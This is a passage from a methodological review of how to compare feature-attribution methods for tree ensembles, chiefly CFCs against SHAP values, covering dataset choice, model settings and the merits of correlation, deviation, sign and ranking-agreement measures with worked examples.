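Doumard and colleagues set their limits because of computing time. Their reference method calculates Shapley values from every possible set of features, which means 8,192 sets for 13 features. The limit on features gave them a complete reference for every dataset, but it also left many datasets with very short rankings. Five datasets have a single feature, so any two methods must rank it the same way. Another 21 have two features and 43 have three, so 69 datasets (23%) have three or fewer. Three features can be ordered in only six ways, so their rankings have little room to differ. Just over half of the datasets have six features or fewer.

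The number of features also affects measures based on the size of the attributions. Doumard and colleagues found that the average absolute gap between each method and their reference shrank as the number of features grew. They suggest this is because each feature then has less influence on the prediction. Two methods with a small gap on a dataset with 13 features may therefore still rank the features differently.

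Only seven of Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets would have met the size limits of the 304-dataset study. The median number of features is 20, and the range is wide enough for Thackshanaramana to show that agreement between models falls as the number of features grows. But only six datasets have more than 50 features and only two have more than 100, so any conclusion about very wide tables is based on few examples.

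Liang and colleagues chose datasets with many features, which suits a test of whether a method can pick out the few that matter. They also removed redundant columns. In the Ozone dataset, they dropped features whose correlation with another exceeded 0.95, leaving 47 of the 72 in the CC18 version. Thackshanaramana used all 72. Methods can differ most in how they divide credit among nearly identical columns, so removing these columns probably raises agreement. Removing them is reasonable when the aim is to find predictive features, but a study of what ordinary users will see should keep them, or run the comparison with and without them, because ordinary tables contain many near-copies.

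### Default or tuned settings

Default settings match what many people run, and they keep researchers from adjusting the models until the result looks good. Both Thackshanaramana and Doumard et al. used them. The argument for tuning is that defaults can produce models too poor to be worth explaining. Olson, La Cava et al. (2017), in *Data-driven advice for applying machine learning to bioinformatics problems*, compared default and tuned settings on the 165 PMLB datasets and found that tuning often improved accuracy by 3–5%, and sometimes by as much as 50%.

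No fixed setting suits every dataset. Olson and colleagues recommended one setting for each of five algorithms, and at least one of the five came within 1% of the best balanced accuracy on 106 of the 165 datasets. Their recommended boosted model has 500 trees with a maximum depth of three. That depth is half the XGBoost default, and the shallower trees should bring CFCs and SHAP values closer together.

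Two of their recommendations for random forests have opposite effects on the gap between CFCs and SHAP values. The first is to use 500 trees, five times the current scikit-learn default. In the two-feature example from the previous section, this would reduce the typical chance error in a CFC from about 0.013 to 0.006. The second is to let each node choose from a quarter of the features. With 64 features, each node would have 16 candidates, compared with 8 under scikit-learn's default for classification, which is the square root of the number of features. More candidates widen the part of the gap that extra trees cannot close.

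Tree depth in a forest usually depends on the minimum number of cases in a leaf. The default of one lets trees grow until their leaves are pure, which matches the conditions under which CFCs converge to SHAP values but also lets the trees fit noise. Larger leaves reduce both overfitting and computation. On one robotics dataset, Liang and colleagues cut TreeSHAP's time from 0.063 to 0.007 seconds per case by raising the minimum from one to five. They repeated their main tests with several leaf sizes and numbers of trees, which is more informative than defending one choice.

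Loecher and Qi name the software they used, but not the settings, random seeds or number of trees. A reader therefore cannot tell which forests and boosted models their result holds for, or whether the trees were deep or shallow.

### Random seeds

A random forest draws different bootstrap samples and candidate features under each seed, so Liang and colleagues fitted five forests to each dataset to see how much the agreement scores depended on the seed.

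Changing the seed may not change a boosted model, because XGBoost by default uses every case and every feature for every tree. Thackshanaramana fitted XGBoost twice to the same training data with different seeds, found that the SHAP rankings matched perfectly (a correlation of 1.000), and took this as proof that variation in training explains none of the disagreement between models. If the fits used the default settings, the rankings would have matched whatever the seeds. Testing the stability of a boosted model requires a different training sample, or settings that draw random cases or features for each tree.

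### Explaining training or held-out cases

A fully grown forest reproduces most of its training labels, so explanations of the training cases include a lot of fitted noise, such as the credit given to passenger ID in the Titanic forest. Explanations of held-out cases show what users will see when the model makes predictions for new people. Liang and colleagues held out a third of each dataset, and Thackshanaramana held out a fifth.

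Thackshanaramana then kept only the held-out cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% on average, because the question was whether models that make the same prediction make it for the same reasons. This removed many borderline cases, so the results do not describe the whole test set.

Holding out a test set from a small dataset leaves few cases to explain. Loecher and Qi illustrate their method with a dataset of 52 cases and nine features, and a test set of one-fifth would contain only 10 or 11 cases. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this by fitting five models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and explaining the cases each model has not seen. The correlations should then be calculated separately for each fifth, because each has its own model.

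### Classes and categories

About half of the original PMLB datasets have more than two classes, and each class has its own attribution table. A study can explain one fixed class, explain every class and average the scores, or keep only two-class problems. Explaining every class loses the least information, but the tables are not independent, because in a forest that outputs probabilities, a feature's attributions for one case add up to zero over the classes. The letter-recognition dataset in CC18 has 26 classes and 16 features, so it yields 416 per-feature correlations, while a two-class problem with 16 features yields 16. Averaging within each dataset first keeps datasets like this one from dominating the results.

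Thackshanaramana describes the study as limited to two-class problems, but at least five of the 24 datasets have between four and ten classes in CC18. A comparison should state which class its attributions explain, because explaining a different class can change the scores for the same model.

Categories raise a similar problem. PMLB turns "Low", "Medium" and "High" into 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the natural order and gives each feature one column. For a category with no order, such as marital status, the numbers are arbitrary, and a tree may need several splits to isolate a value in the middle. One-hot encoding avoids the false order but creates the adding-up problem with SHAP values described earlier. Whole numbers are simpler for comparing two methods on the same model, but one-hot encoding is better when the study should reflect how people usually prepare unordered categories.

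### Models that predict poorly

A model that does no better than guessing has mostly fitted noise, so we learn nothing about the world from its explanations. It can still be used to compare the two methods, because both must divide its output among the features, and people do explain weak models. It is safest to set a cutoff for predictive performance before looking at the agreement scores, then report the results with and without the models below it.

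Plain accuracy is a bad basis for the cutoff. Thackshanaramana reports an accuracy of 0.899 on a bank-marketing dataset, but a model that always predicted the larger class would score about 0.885, since CC18 lists the ratio of the smaller class to the larger as 0.13. That model's balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

### Why many datasets are not a random sample

The 164 datasets mostly represent small, complete classification tables that researchers were allowed to publish and found convenient to reuse. OpenML holds datasets that volunteers chose to upload, and PMLB holds those that earlier curators had collected, excluding any with missing values. Hospital records with many gaps, or a bank's table of millions of customers, are unlikely to appear. A random sample of prediction problems isn't possible because there is no list of all such problems to draw from.

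Olson and colleagues found a sign of this in their results. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Gradient boosting clearly beat most of the others on PMLB, so they concluded that PMLB's problems are a related subset of all possible problems. They warned that similarity among datasets could make results look more statistically significant than they are. They also argued that their results apply in practice because most of the data came from real applications. Both points apply to comparisons of explanations.

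Different studies also reuse the same data. Eighteen of Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets appear in CC18 in some version, and the 24 include two of the six classification datasets that Liang and colleagues used. Two studies may therefore reach the same conclusion partly because they examined the same data.

Adding datasets from the same repositories gives a more precise average for those repositories, but it does not make the datasets more like a hospital's or a bank's data. Researchers can show these limits by grouping related datasets and reporting agreement separately for narrow and wide tables, weak and strong models, and small and large samples. A reader whose data has 200 correlated features can then check whether any of the datasets resemble their own.

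## Measuring agreement on individual predictions

Two explanation methods applied to the same model and cases produce two attribution tables of the same shape, which can be compared by column or by row. Comparing columns gives a correlation for each feature over all cases (the per-feature correlation), while comparing rows gives a correlation for each case over all features (the per-case correlation). The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the methods agree. Loecher and Qi compared columns, which gave them one correlation for every feature in each of their 164 datasets. Most other studies compare rows, including Sutera and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared rows for six explanation methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

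### Columns against rows

Suppose two methods give the same attributions for every feature except income, where the second method's attribution is always half the first's. Income's per-feature correlation is still 1, because one column is an exact multiple of the other. If the first method gives an applicant attributions of 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt, the second gives 0.15 and 0.20, so the main reason for the decision switches from income to debt. If these are the only two features, the per-case correlation is −1.

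CFCs and SHAP values cannot differ in exactly this way because both are additive. When they start from the same average output, each row has the same sum in both tables, so any credit that income loses must go to other features. But additivity does not remove the problem. Suppose a dataset contains both annual and monthly income, which are near-copies. One method always gives annual income 60% of the pair's joint credit, the other always gives it 40%, and they agree on all other features. Every row sum then matches, and each column is a fixed multiple of its counterpart, so all the per-feature correlations are 1. Yet the two methods rank the pair in opposite orders for every applicant.

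Explanation methods divide credit between related features differently. Doumard and colleagues examined a heart disease dataset of 462 South African men, in which obesity and adiposity (body fat) have a correlation of 0.72. LIME and the SHAP methods ranked obesity second from last, while methods that calculate Shapley values from groups of features ranked it higher. Doumard and colleagues suspect that the correlation between the two features explains the difference.

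Two methods can also correlate perfectly within each case but not within each feature. Suppose the first method gives income attributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in three cases, and the second method's attributions are the first's multiplied by 1, 2 and 4 in those cases. Every per-case correlation is 1, but the second method's income attributions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so the per-feature correlation for income is −0.87. A similar mismatch occurs when an analyst converts log-odds attributions to probabilities by rescaling each case to the right total, because the scaling factor varies from case to case.

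### The two-feature tree again

The tree that outputs 1 only when A and B are both yes, and splits on A first, shows how the measures behave on real CFCs and SHAP values. Over its four equally common cases, A's CFCs are −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and its SHAP values are −0.125, −0.375, 0.125 and 0.375. The usual correlation coefficient, named after the statistician Karl Pearson, is:

r = the sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y), divided by the square root of [the sum of (x − mean of x)² × the sum of (y − mean of y)²]

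All the means here are zero. For A, the calculation is 0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.3125), or about 0.89. For B, it is 0.375 / √(0.5 × 0.3125), or about 0.95.

Each of the eight CFCs differs from its SHAP value by 0.125, half the average size of an attribution, even though many readers would call those correlations high. The global importances are identical under the two methods, so comparing them would not reveal these differences.

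Other work has found the same gap between global and local agreement. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) compares the two versions of TreeSHAP on XGBoost models of how students use tutoring software. Both versions ranked the features the same way, but the sizes of individual attributions visibly differed in at least one instance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation of 0.91 between its own global importances and TreeSHAP's, but warns that this does not make the local attributions equivalent.

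A single tree is an unfavourable case for CFCs. If 55 trees in a forest of 100 split on A first and 45 split on B first, the correlation for A rises from 0.89 to 0.999. *Explainable Scores For Randomized Tree Ensembles* (Lai, 2022) reports the same effect from work with Loecher. Loecher and Qi also mention similar results for single classification trees. The two-feature tree gives reason for caution about that remark, because column correlations can be near 0.9 even when single attributions differ greatly.

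Per-case correlations are almost uninformative for this tree. Two points always lie on a straight line, so with two features the correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined. It is 1 for the cases (0,1) and (1,0), and undefined for the other two because SHAP gives A and B the same value, which makes the formula divide by zero.

The per-case correlation becomes misleading when the table has more columns. If we add eight features that the tree never uses, all with attributions of zero, the correlation for (1,1) goes from undefined to 0.94, although the two methods still disagree about A and B exactly as before. The correlation is high because both methods separate the two used features from the eight unused ones. In a wide table with a few strong features, a high per-case correlation may mean only that both methods found the strong ones.

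### What each measure can detect

The table applies seven measures to the two-feature tree, without the extra columns.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the tree | Differences it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-feature Pearson correlation | formula above, column against column | 0.89 for A, 0.95 for B | a feature's scale and offset |
| R-squared of a fitted line | square of the per-feature correlation | 0.80 for A, 0.90 for B | scale, offset, and a relation that runs backwards |
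| Per-case Pearson correlation | formula above, row against row | 1 in two cases, undefined in two | a case's scale and offset |
| Cosine similarity | sum of products in a row, divided by the lengths of the two rows | 0.71 to 0.99 | a case's scale |
| Mean absolute deviation | average size of the gap over all cases and features | 0.125 | whether the gap changes a sign or an order |
| Euclidean distance | square root of the summed squared gaps in a row | 0.18 in every case | whether the gap changes a sign or an order |
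| Sign agreement | share of attributions with the same sign | 6 of 8 | all differences in size |

#### Correlation and fitted lines

Medical researchers found long ago, when comparing instruments, that a high correlation does not establish agreement. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* compares two meters that record how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings have a correlation of 0.94, which shows that the readings are related, not that they agree. Points on any straight line give a perfect correlation, but two instruments agree perfectly only when the points lie on the line of equality, where both readings are the same.

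Correlation does not detect a constant offset between two sets of attributions, but such an offset can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a model's log-odds rise by 0.02 with each year of age, and age does not interact with any other feature. Two analysts use background data with average ages of 40 and 50. For a person of 45, the first analyst's attribution for age is +0.10 and the second's is −0.10. The first analyst's attribution is 0.20 higher for everyone, so the per-feature correlation for age is exactly 1, even though the two attributions have opposite signs for everyone between 40 and 50.

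R-squared is the share of the variation in one column that a straight line fitted to the other column explains. Loecher and Qi report it for each feature in their illustrative dataset. With a single predictor, it is the square of the Pearson correlation, so it adds no information and loses the sign. For example, correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both give an R-squared of 0.81.

The slope and intercept of the fitted line are more useful because they measure the scale and offset that the correlation leaves out. Two methods that agree have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. In the two-feature tree, a line that predicts SHAP values from CFCs has an intercept of 0 for both features, with a slope of 1 for A and 0.75 for B. B has the higher R-squared, but its slope is further from 1 because its CFCs are too spread out. The slope also depends on which method is the predictor (predicting CFCs from SHAP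 values gives 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B), so a study has to state the direction.

Correlation also depends on how widely the attributions vary. If two methods differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02, their correlation is about 0.98 for a feature whose attributions have a standard deviation of 0.10, but about 0.45 for one whose attributions have a standard deviation of 0.01. A low correlation for a weak feature may therefore reflect differences too small for any user to notice.

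#### Deviation and distance

Mean absolute deviation measures the gap directly. For n cases and p features, the version that Doumard and colleagues used, with full Shapley values as the reference, is:

deviation = (1 / n) × the sum over cases of [(1 / p) × the sum over features of |attribution − reference attribution|]

The deviation is in the same units as the model's output, so a deviation of 0.03 on a probability means that attributions are off by three percentage points on average. This only works when both methods explain the same output. Doumard and colleagues had to exclude path-dependent TreeSHAP from this comparison for XGBoost because the software gave its values in log-odds and the reference was in probabilities. They could still have calculated a correlation between the two, but it would not have revealed the mismatch.

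Adding the eight unused columns to the two-feature tree cuts the mean absolute deviation from 0.125 to 0.025, because the sum of the gaps stays the same while the number of features grows fivefold. The deviation can therefore shrink in wider datasets, as it did for Doumard and colleagues, without any real improvement. Dividing the summed gaps by the summed absolute attributions of the reference avoids this problem. That ratio is 50% with or without the extra columns, so it is better for comparing datasets of different widths.

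Euclidean distance treats each row as a point and measures how far apart two points are. It squares the gaps, so a single large gap counts more than several small ones. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) used it in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* to compare six methods on random forests, and reported each method's average distance to the others. On a heart disease dataset, the average was 0.40 for TreeSHAP, 0.45 for CFCs and 1.2 for LIME. But three of the six methods were versions of SHAP, so each of those had two similar methods lowering its average. The direct distance between CFCs and TreeSHAP would better measure how well one replaces the other.

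Two explanations can be a small distance apart and still rank features differently. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions repeatedly with sampling-based versions of SHAP and different background data. On a credit dataset with 10 features, they compared explanations based on a compressed background with those based on all the training data. The mean Euclidean distance was only 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model. Yet for a decision tree, the three most important features changed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons. Features with nearly equal attributions can swap ranks after a tiny change. The study compared reruns of one method, but the same can happen when comparing CFCs with SHAP values.

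To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues calculated how far apart two random explanations would be. Each random explanation divides a total credit T among d features, and r leading features receive a share ρ of it on average. The expected squared distance is:

2T² / (κ + 1) × [1 − ρ² / r − (1 − ρ)² / (d − r)]

A larger κ makes the random explanations vary less, and the total T is fixed at 0.4. For example, with 10 features, three of which together receive 80% of the credit, and κ = 9, the square root is about 0.16. Distances of 0.026 to 0.051 look small beside that. However, because T is fixed, the reference is lenient for cases whose attributions are small overall, where a small change most easily reorders the features. Hwang and colleagues call their references pragmatic yardsticks.

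Cosine similarity compares the directions of two rows and ignores their lengths, which are the overall sizes of the explanations. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses the corresponding distance, 1 minus the similarity. This suits a comparison in which one method gives systematically smaller values for a whole case. Unlike the per-case correlation, cosine similarity does not subtract the row's average, so it is defined even when all the attributions in a row are equal. For the two-feature tree, the lowest similarity is 0.71, for the case in which both features are no, because the CFCs give all the credit to A and SHAP splits it equally.

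#### Signs

Sign agreement is the share of attributions that have the same sign under both methods. It matters because a user who learns that income counted against an application will act differently from one who learns that it helped. None of the other measures isolates differences in sign. For example, a gap of 0.04 between two methods adds the same amount to the mean absolute deviation whether their attributions are 0.30 and 0.34 or −0.02 and 0.02, although only the second pair differs in sign.

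Studies often discard the signs of feature scores before comparing explanation methods. Sutera and colleagues had good reason to do this, because the signs of local MDI scores and CFCs mean different things. Ayad and colleagues report notable differences in sign between methods but do not measure how often they occur.

Sign agreement needs a rule for attributions at or near zero. In the two-feature tree, no attribution has opposite signs under the two methods, but B's CFC is 0 in two cases where its SHAP value is not. Sign agreement is 75% if those count as mismatches and 100% if the researcher leaves them out. A sensible rule is to count a pair of attributions only if at least one method gives the feature more than, say, 5% of the case's total absolute attribution. Otherwise, random flips around zero in dozens of unimportant features can outweigh the few signs that a user would see.

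### Features with almost no importance

Correlation works worst for features that the model hardly uses. If no tree splits on a feature, both methods give it an attribution of zero for every prediction, so the attributions don't vary and the correlation is undefined. A study should count such features as neither agreement nor disagreement and report how many there were.

An undefined correlation can also hide a real difference. Suppose the held-out cases for the two-feature tree all have A = no. Those cases never reach the split on B, so B's CFCs are all 0, while its SHAP values are −0.125 or 0.125. The correlation for B is undefined because its CFCs are constant. Software that silently omits undefined values would leave out B, the only feature with zero attribution under one method and nonzero attribution under the other. The mean absolute deviation, which is defined for every feature, would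 be 0.125 for B.

Other weak features get a perfect correlation too easily. If a yes/no feature does not interact with others, each method gives it only two values, and two such columns always have a correlation of 1 or −1. A single unusual case can also produce a perfect correlation. Suppose both methods give a feature zero in 51 of 52 cases, and in the remaining case one method gives it 0.010 and the other 0.001. The correlation is exactly 1, although one value is ten times the other.

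Loecher and Qi saw a peak at 1 in their distribution of correlations and attributed it to features with little or no importance. They therefore also plotted the distribution for only the features that make up 80% of the total importance in each dataset, which removed about half of the features. For example, if six features have 50%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the total importance, the filter keeps the first three, which add up to 82%, and removes the other three.

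The filter is a reasonable guard against meaningless correlations, but it also removes features that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose a rare condition raises the predicted risk by 0.40 for the one patient in 100 who has it, and lowers it by about 0.004 for everyone else. Its global importance is 0.008, less than half that of a feature that moves every prediction by 0.02. A filter based on global importance may well drop the condition, even though the condition could be the main reason for the prediction in every patient who has it. Loecher and Qi themselves list the discovery of rare but large mortality risks among the achievements of SHAP values.

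Loecher and Qi do not specify whether the 80% refers to SHAP or CFC importance. If SHAP importance sets the cutoff, the comparison drops features that CFCs rate highly and SHAP rates low, and so misses disagreements it is supposed to find. Keeping every feature that reaches the cutoff under either method avoids this bias.

Repeating the analysis with cutoffs of 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% shows how much the filter affects the result. The result could move in either direction, because weak features include both easy correlations of 1 and low correlations caused by narrow ranges. A plot of each feature's correlation against its share of importance shows which of these dominates. A researcher can also drop the cutoff and weight each correlation by the feature's importance. If a feature with 90% of the importance has a correlation of 0.99 and one with 10% has a correlation of 0.30, the weighted average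 is 0.92 and the plain average is 0.65. The weighted average reflects most of the importance that the methods assign, but it has the same weakness as the filter for rare conditions, so individual cases also need to be checked.

### Choosing a measure by its use

The comparison should follow the direction in which people read the attribution table. An analyst who plots the attributions for age across all patients, to see where risk starts to rise, reads down a column. The per-feature correlation suits this use, along with the slope and intercept of the fitted line, because shifting or stretching a column changes the plot but not the correlation.

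For a refused loan applicant, it matters whether both methods give the same main reasons for their own case, in the same direction. The researcher should therefore check whether the larger attributions have the same sign and whether the leading features come in the same order. The results should include the share of cases that fail this check, because an average can hide them. In additional tests, Sutera and colleagues correlated local MDI with CFCs for each case. The average correlation was similar on images of handwritten digits (0.92) and breast cancer data (0.90). However, 99% of the digits had a correlation of at least 0.75, compared with 91% of the breast cancer cases, so about one patient in eleven would have received a noticeably different explanation.

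*To trust or not to trust an explanation* distinguishes using explanations for single decisions from using them in model development. A developer choosing between models can rely on the average quality of the explanations, but an applicant receives only one explanation and needs it to be correct.

When people quote attributions as amounts, such as "your debt lowered your score by 12 points", researchers should measure agreement by the mean absolute deviation in the units of the output and also report the largest gaps. This measure does not suit comparisons with LIME. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that LIME measures how the output responds to small changes around a case, while SHAP measures the effect of the case's departure from background values. Comparisons between the two should therefore use the signs and order of the attributions.

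The most demanding use is replacing SHAP values with CFCs in software whose users will read the results in several ways. This requires per-feature correlations with slopes near 1, a small relative deviation, and few cases where signs or leading features change. The researcher should set the limits before seeing the results, in terms a user would recognise, such as the main reason for a prediction differing in no more than one case in 100.

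## Measuring agreement between importance rankings

Many people who use explanations read only the order of the features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. All but one said score sizes from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, they compared which features came top (21 of 25), the direction of each feature's effect (19), the order of the top features (18), and the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). Measures of ranking agreement turn these judgments into numbers, but some give high scores to rankings that have little in common.

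### From attributions to a ranking

For a single case, the usual ranking sorts the features by absolute attribution, largest first. For a whole model, it sorts them by global importance, the mean absolute attribution over all cases.

Averaging loses the direction of each effect and the differences between cases. It can even reverse the order. Suppose the output for each of two cases is 0.5 above the average, and two methods divide that between features A and B as follows.

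| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | A 0.6, B −0.1 | A 0.2, B 0.3 | A 0.4, B 0.2 |
| Method 2 | A 0.3, B 0.2 | A −0.1, B 0.6 | A 0.2, B 0.4 |

Both methods rank A first in case 1 and B first in case 2, yet they rank the features in opposite orders for the model as a whole, because the mean gives more weight to cases with large attributions. Two methods can also give identical global importances but different attributions for single cases, as in the two-feature tree. A study of both local and global explanations therefore has to compare both kinds of ranking.

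Sorting features by signed attribution can give a different ranking from sorting by absolute attribution. If one method gives income, debt and age attributions of 0.40, 0.10 and −0.05, and another gives −0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the absolute rankings are identical, although the signs for income and age differ. The signed rankings have a correlation of −0.5. But a signed ranking puts the feature that lowered the output most in last place, where a reader would expect the least important one. Thackshanaramana writes the formula for disagreement in terms of signed SHAP values, but justifies it by how people talk about the "top factor", which is an absolute ranking. A study should state which ranking it used.

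### Two lists with different members

Thackshanaramana gives a worked example from criminal justice in which XGBoost and logistic regression both predict that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. The example compares two models instead of two explanation methods, but the arithmetic is the same. Each model's list has five features, including one that the other list omits. The table ranks each list's missing feature sixth.

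| Feature | XGBoost weight | Rank | Logistic regression weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | not listed | 6 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Race | not listed | 6 | 0.05 | 5 |

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With d features and no ties, it simplifies to:

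rho = 1 − 6 × the sum of squared rank differences / (d³ − d)

The rank differences here are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 12. Rho is therefore 1 − 72/210, or 0.66.

The paper reports a rho of 0.30, which does not follow from the lists. The difference matters because only the printed value falls below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. Comparing the two printed rows of weights position by position gives a rho of 1, since both run from largest to smallest. A rho as low as 0.30 would require at least 13 features, with the unlisted ones ranked in almost opposite orders. But the weights in each list already add up to 1.00, which leaves nothing for other features if the weights are shares of the total. The error is in an illustration and has little bearing on the paper's main results, which come from complete attribution tables.

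Rho has no single correct value when two lists contain different features. The same two lists give 0.60 on their four shared features, 0.60 on the five features in the XGBoost list, and 0.80 on the five in the logistic regression list. Ranking unlisted features last is reasonable, because a feature outside the top five must rank below those inside it. If a list leaves out several features, they should tie for last place. It is better to keep the full attribution table and rank every feature. That isn't possible with published top-five lists or LIME explanations that keep only a few features, so the report should state which rule it used for those comparisons.

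### Measures that use the whole list

Kendall's tau counts pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature first and discordant if they don't:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Six features form 15 pairs. The two lists order four of them differently: prior convictions and age, charge degree and sex, juvenile felonies and sex, and juvenile felonies and race. Tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. Tau is often lower than rho, as it is for these lists, so a threshold chosen for one should not be applied to the other.

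Krishna and colleagues' pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, here 11/15 or 0.73. Without ties it equals (1 + tau)/2, so it gives the same information as tau on a scale that makes agreement look higher. It is useful for comparing rankings on a chosen set of features. For a user who cares only about whether prior convictions matter more than age, the score is 0 because these lists order those two features differently.

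Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. For m rankings of d features:

W = 12S / [m² × (d³ − d)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank across the methods and the average total. In the example, the totals are 3, 3, 7, 10, 8 and 11, their average is 7, and S is 58. W is 696/840, or 0.83. This is much higher than rho because W runs from 0 to 1, while rho runs from −1 to 1. For two rankings, W equals (1 + rho)/2, so exact opposites score 0 and unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. For m rankings, the average rho over all pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

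*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used W to compare the SHAP rankings of 100 boosted models trained to explain a car's actions in traffic. The average W was 0.32, which converts to an average rho of 0.31. The two numbers are nearly equal with 100 rankings, but with only two rankings a W of 0.32 would mean a rho of −0.36. W should always be reported with the number of rankings or the average rho.

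### Measures that favour the top of the list

Rho and tau treat a swap between the last two features the same as a swap between the first two. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, shows the effect by ranking about four million English Wikipedia pages with several measures of how central a page is. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank had nearly the same top 20 pages, but their tau was only 0.75 because the millions of obscure pages at the bottom were in slightly different orders. The rankings by closeness and by harmonic centrality had a tau of 0.92, but their top 20 lists had no pages in common.

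Vigna's solution is a weighted tau, in which a pair counts more if its features rank high:

weight of a pair = 1 / (rank of one feature) + 1 / (rank of the other)

Weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. Because an item's rank can differ between the two lists, the calculation uses each list's ranks in turn and averages the two results. On Wikipedia, weighted tau raised the agreement between incoming links and PageRank to 0.95 and lowered the agreement between closeness and harmonic centrality to 0.28. Weights that fell more slowly with rank gave almost the same results as ordinary tau, and weights that fell with the square of the rank made all the sensible measures look identical.

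In the recidivism example, the total weight is 12.25. With XGBoost's ranks, the swap between prior convictions and age has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the other three discordant pairs have a combined weight of 1.4, so the coefficient is 1 − 2 × 2.9/12.25, or 0.53. With the logistic regression ranks it is 0.52, and the average is 0.52. This top-weighted score is higher than ordinary tau, even though the lists disagree about the most important feature, because both rank the same two features above the rest.

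Another option is to replace each rank by its Savage score, the sum of 1/j for j from that rank to d, and compute the Pearson correlation. With six features, the scores run from 2.45 for first place to 0.17 for last, and the correlation in the example is 0.62. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several more weighted versions of rho and tau. They measure similar things, so a study needs only one, chosen in advance.

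#### Top-k lists

Krishna and colleagues propose four measures for the k most important features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement, also called top-k overlap, is the number of features in both lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement is the number of features in both lists that also have the same rank, divided by k.
- Sign agreement is the number of features in both lists that also have the same sign, divided by k.
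- Signed rank agreement counts only the features that match in both rank and sign, divided by k.

In the example, the top three features are prior convictions, age and charge degree in one list, and age, prior convictions and sex in the other. The lists share two features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither shared feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. Sign agreement depends on the features' signs, which the example doesn't include. It would be 2/3 if each shared feature pushed the prediction in the same direction in both lists, and 1/3 if only age's direction differed.

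Rank agreement is strict. If one method puts an extra feature at the top and leaves the rest in the same order, every later feature moves down one place and rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement ignores order. Hwang and colleagues used the related Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. In this example, the Jaccard index for the top three features is 2/4 = 0.5. For a given k, feature agreement determines the Jaccard index, so reporting both adds no information.

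The result depends heavily on k. Feature agreement in the example is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3, 0.75 for k = 4 and 0.80 for k = 5. A researcher who picks k after seeing these numbers could report perfect agreement or none.

#### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single k by averaging the feature agreement at every depth, with weights that shrink further down the list. For two complete rankings of the same d features, Hwang and colleagues use:

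RBO = (1 − p) × the sum over k from 1 to d of [p^(k−1) × feature agreement at k] + p^d

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. It can be read as the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next, so the average reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) uses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for readers who look at 5, 10 and 20 search results. Those values suit long lists of web pages. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features, so p is 5/6 for six features.

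With p = 5/6, RBO in the example is 0.75. With p = 0.5, which represents a reader who looks at two features on average, it is 0.44, because half the weight is on the first place, where the lists disagree. With p = 0.9, it is 0.84.

RBO was designed for lists that may be incomplete and have different members, so it is a good choice when only top-five lists are available. The usual estimate assumes that agreement stays the same beyond the last visible depth, and it needs no rule for ranking unlisted features. For the two original five-feature lists, whose agreement at depth five is 0.8, the estimate is 0.67 with p = 5/6.

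### Agreement by chance

The table shows the example's score on each measure, with d = 6 and no ties. It also shows the average score of two random rankings and the lowest possible score.

| Measure | Example | Random average | Lowest possible | Extra weight for the top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.66 | 0 | −1 | no |
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 | 0 | −1 | no |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | no |
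| Kendall's W | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 | no |
| Weighted tau | 0.52 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.62 | 0 | −0.83 | yes |
| RBO, p = 5/6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | yes |
| Top-3 feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | counts only the top 3 |
| Top-3 Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | counts only the top 3 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | counts only the top 3 |

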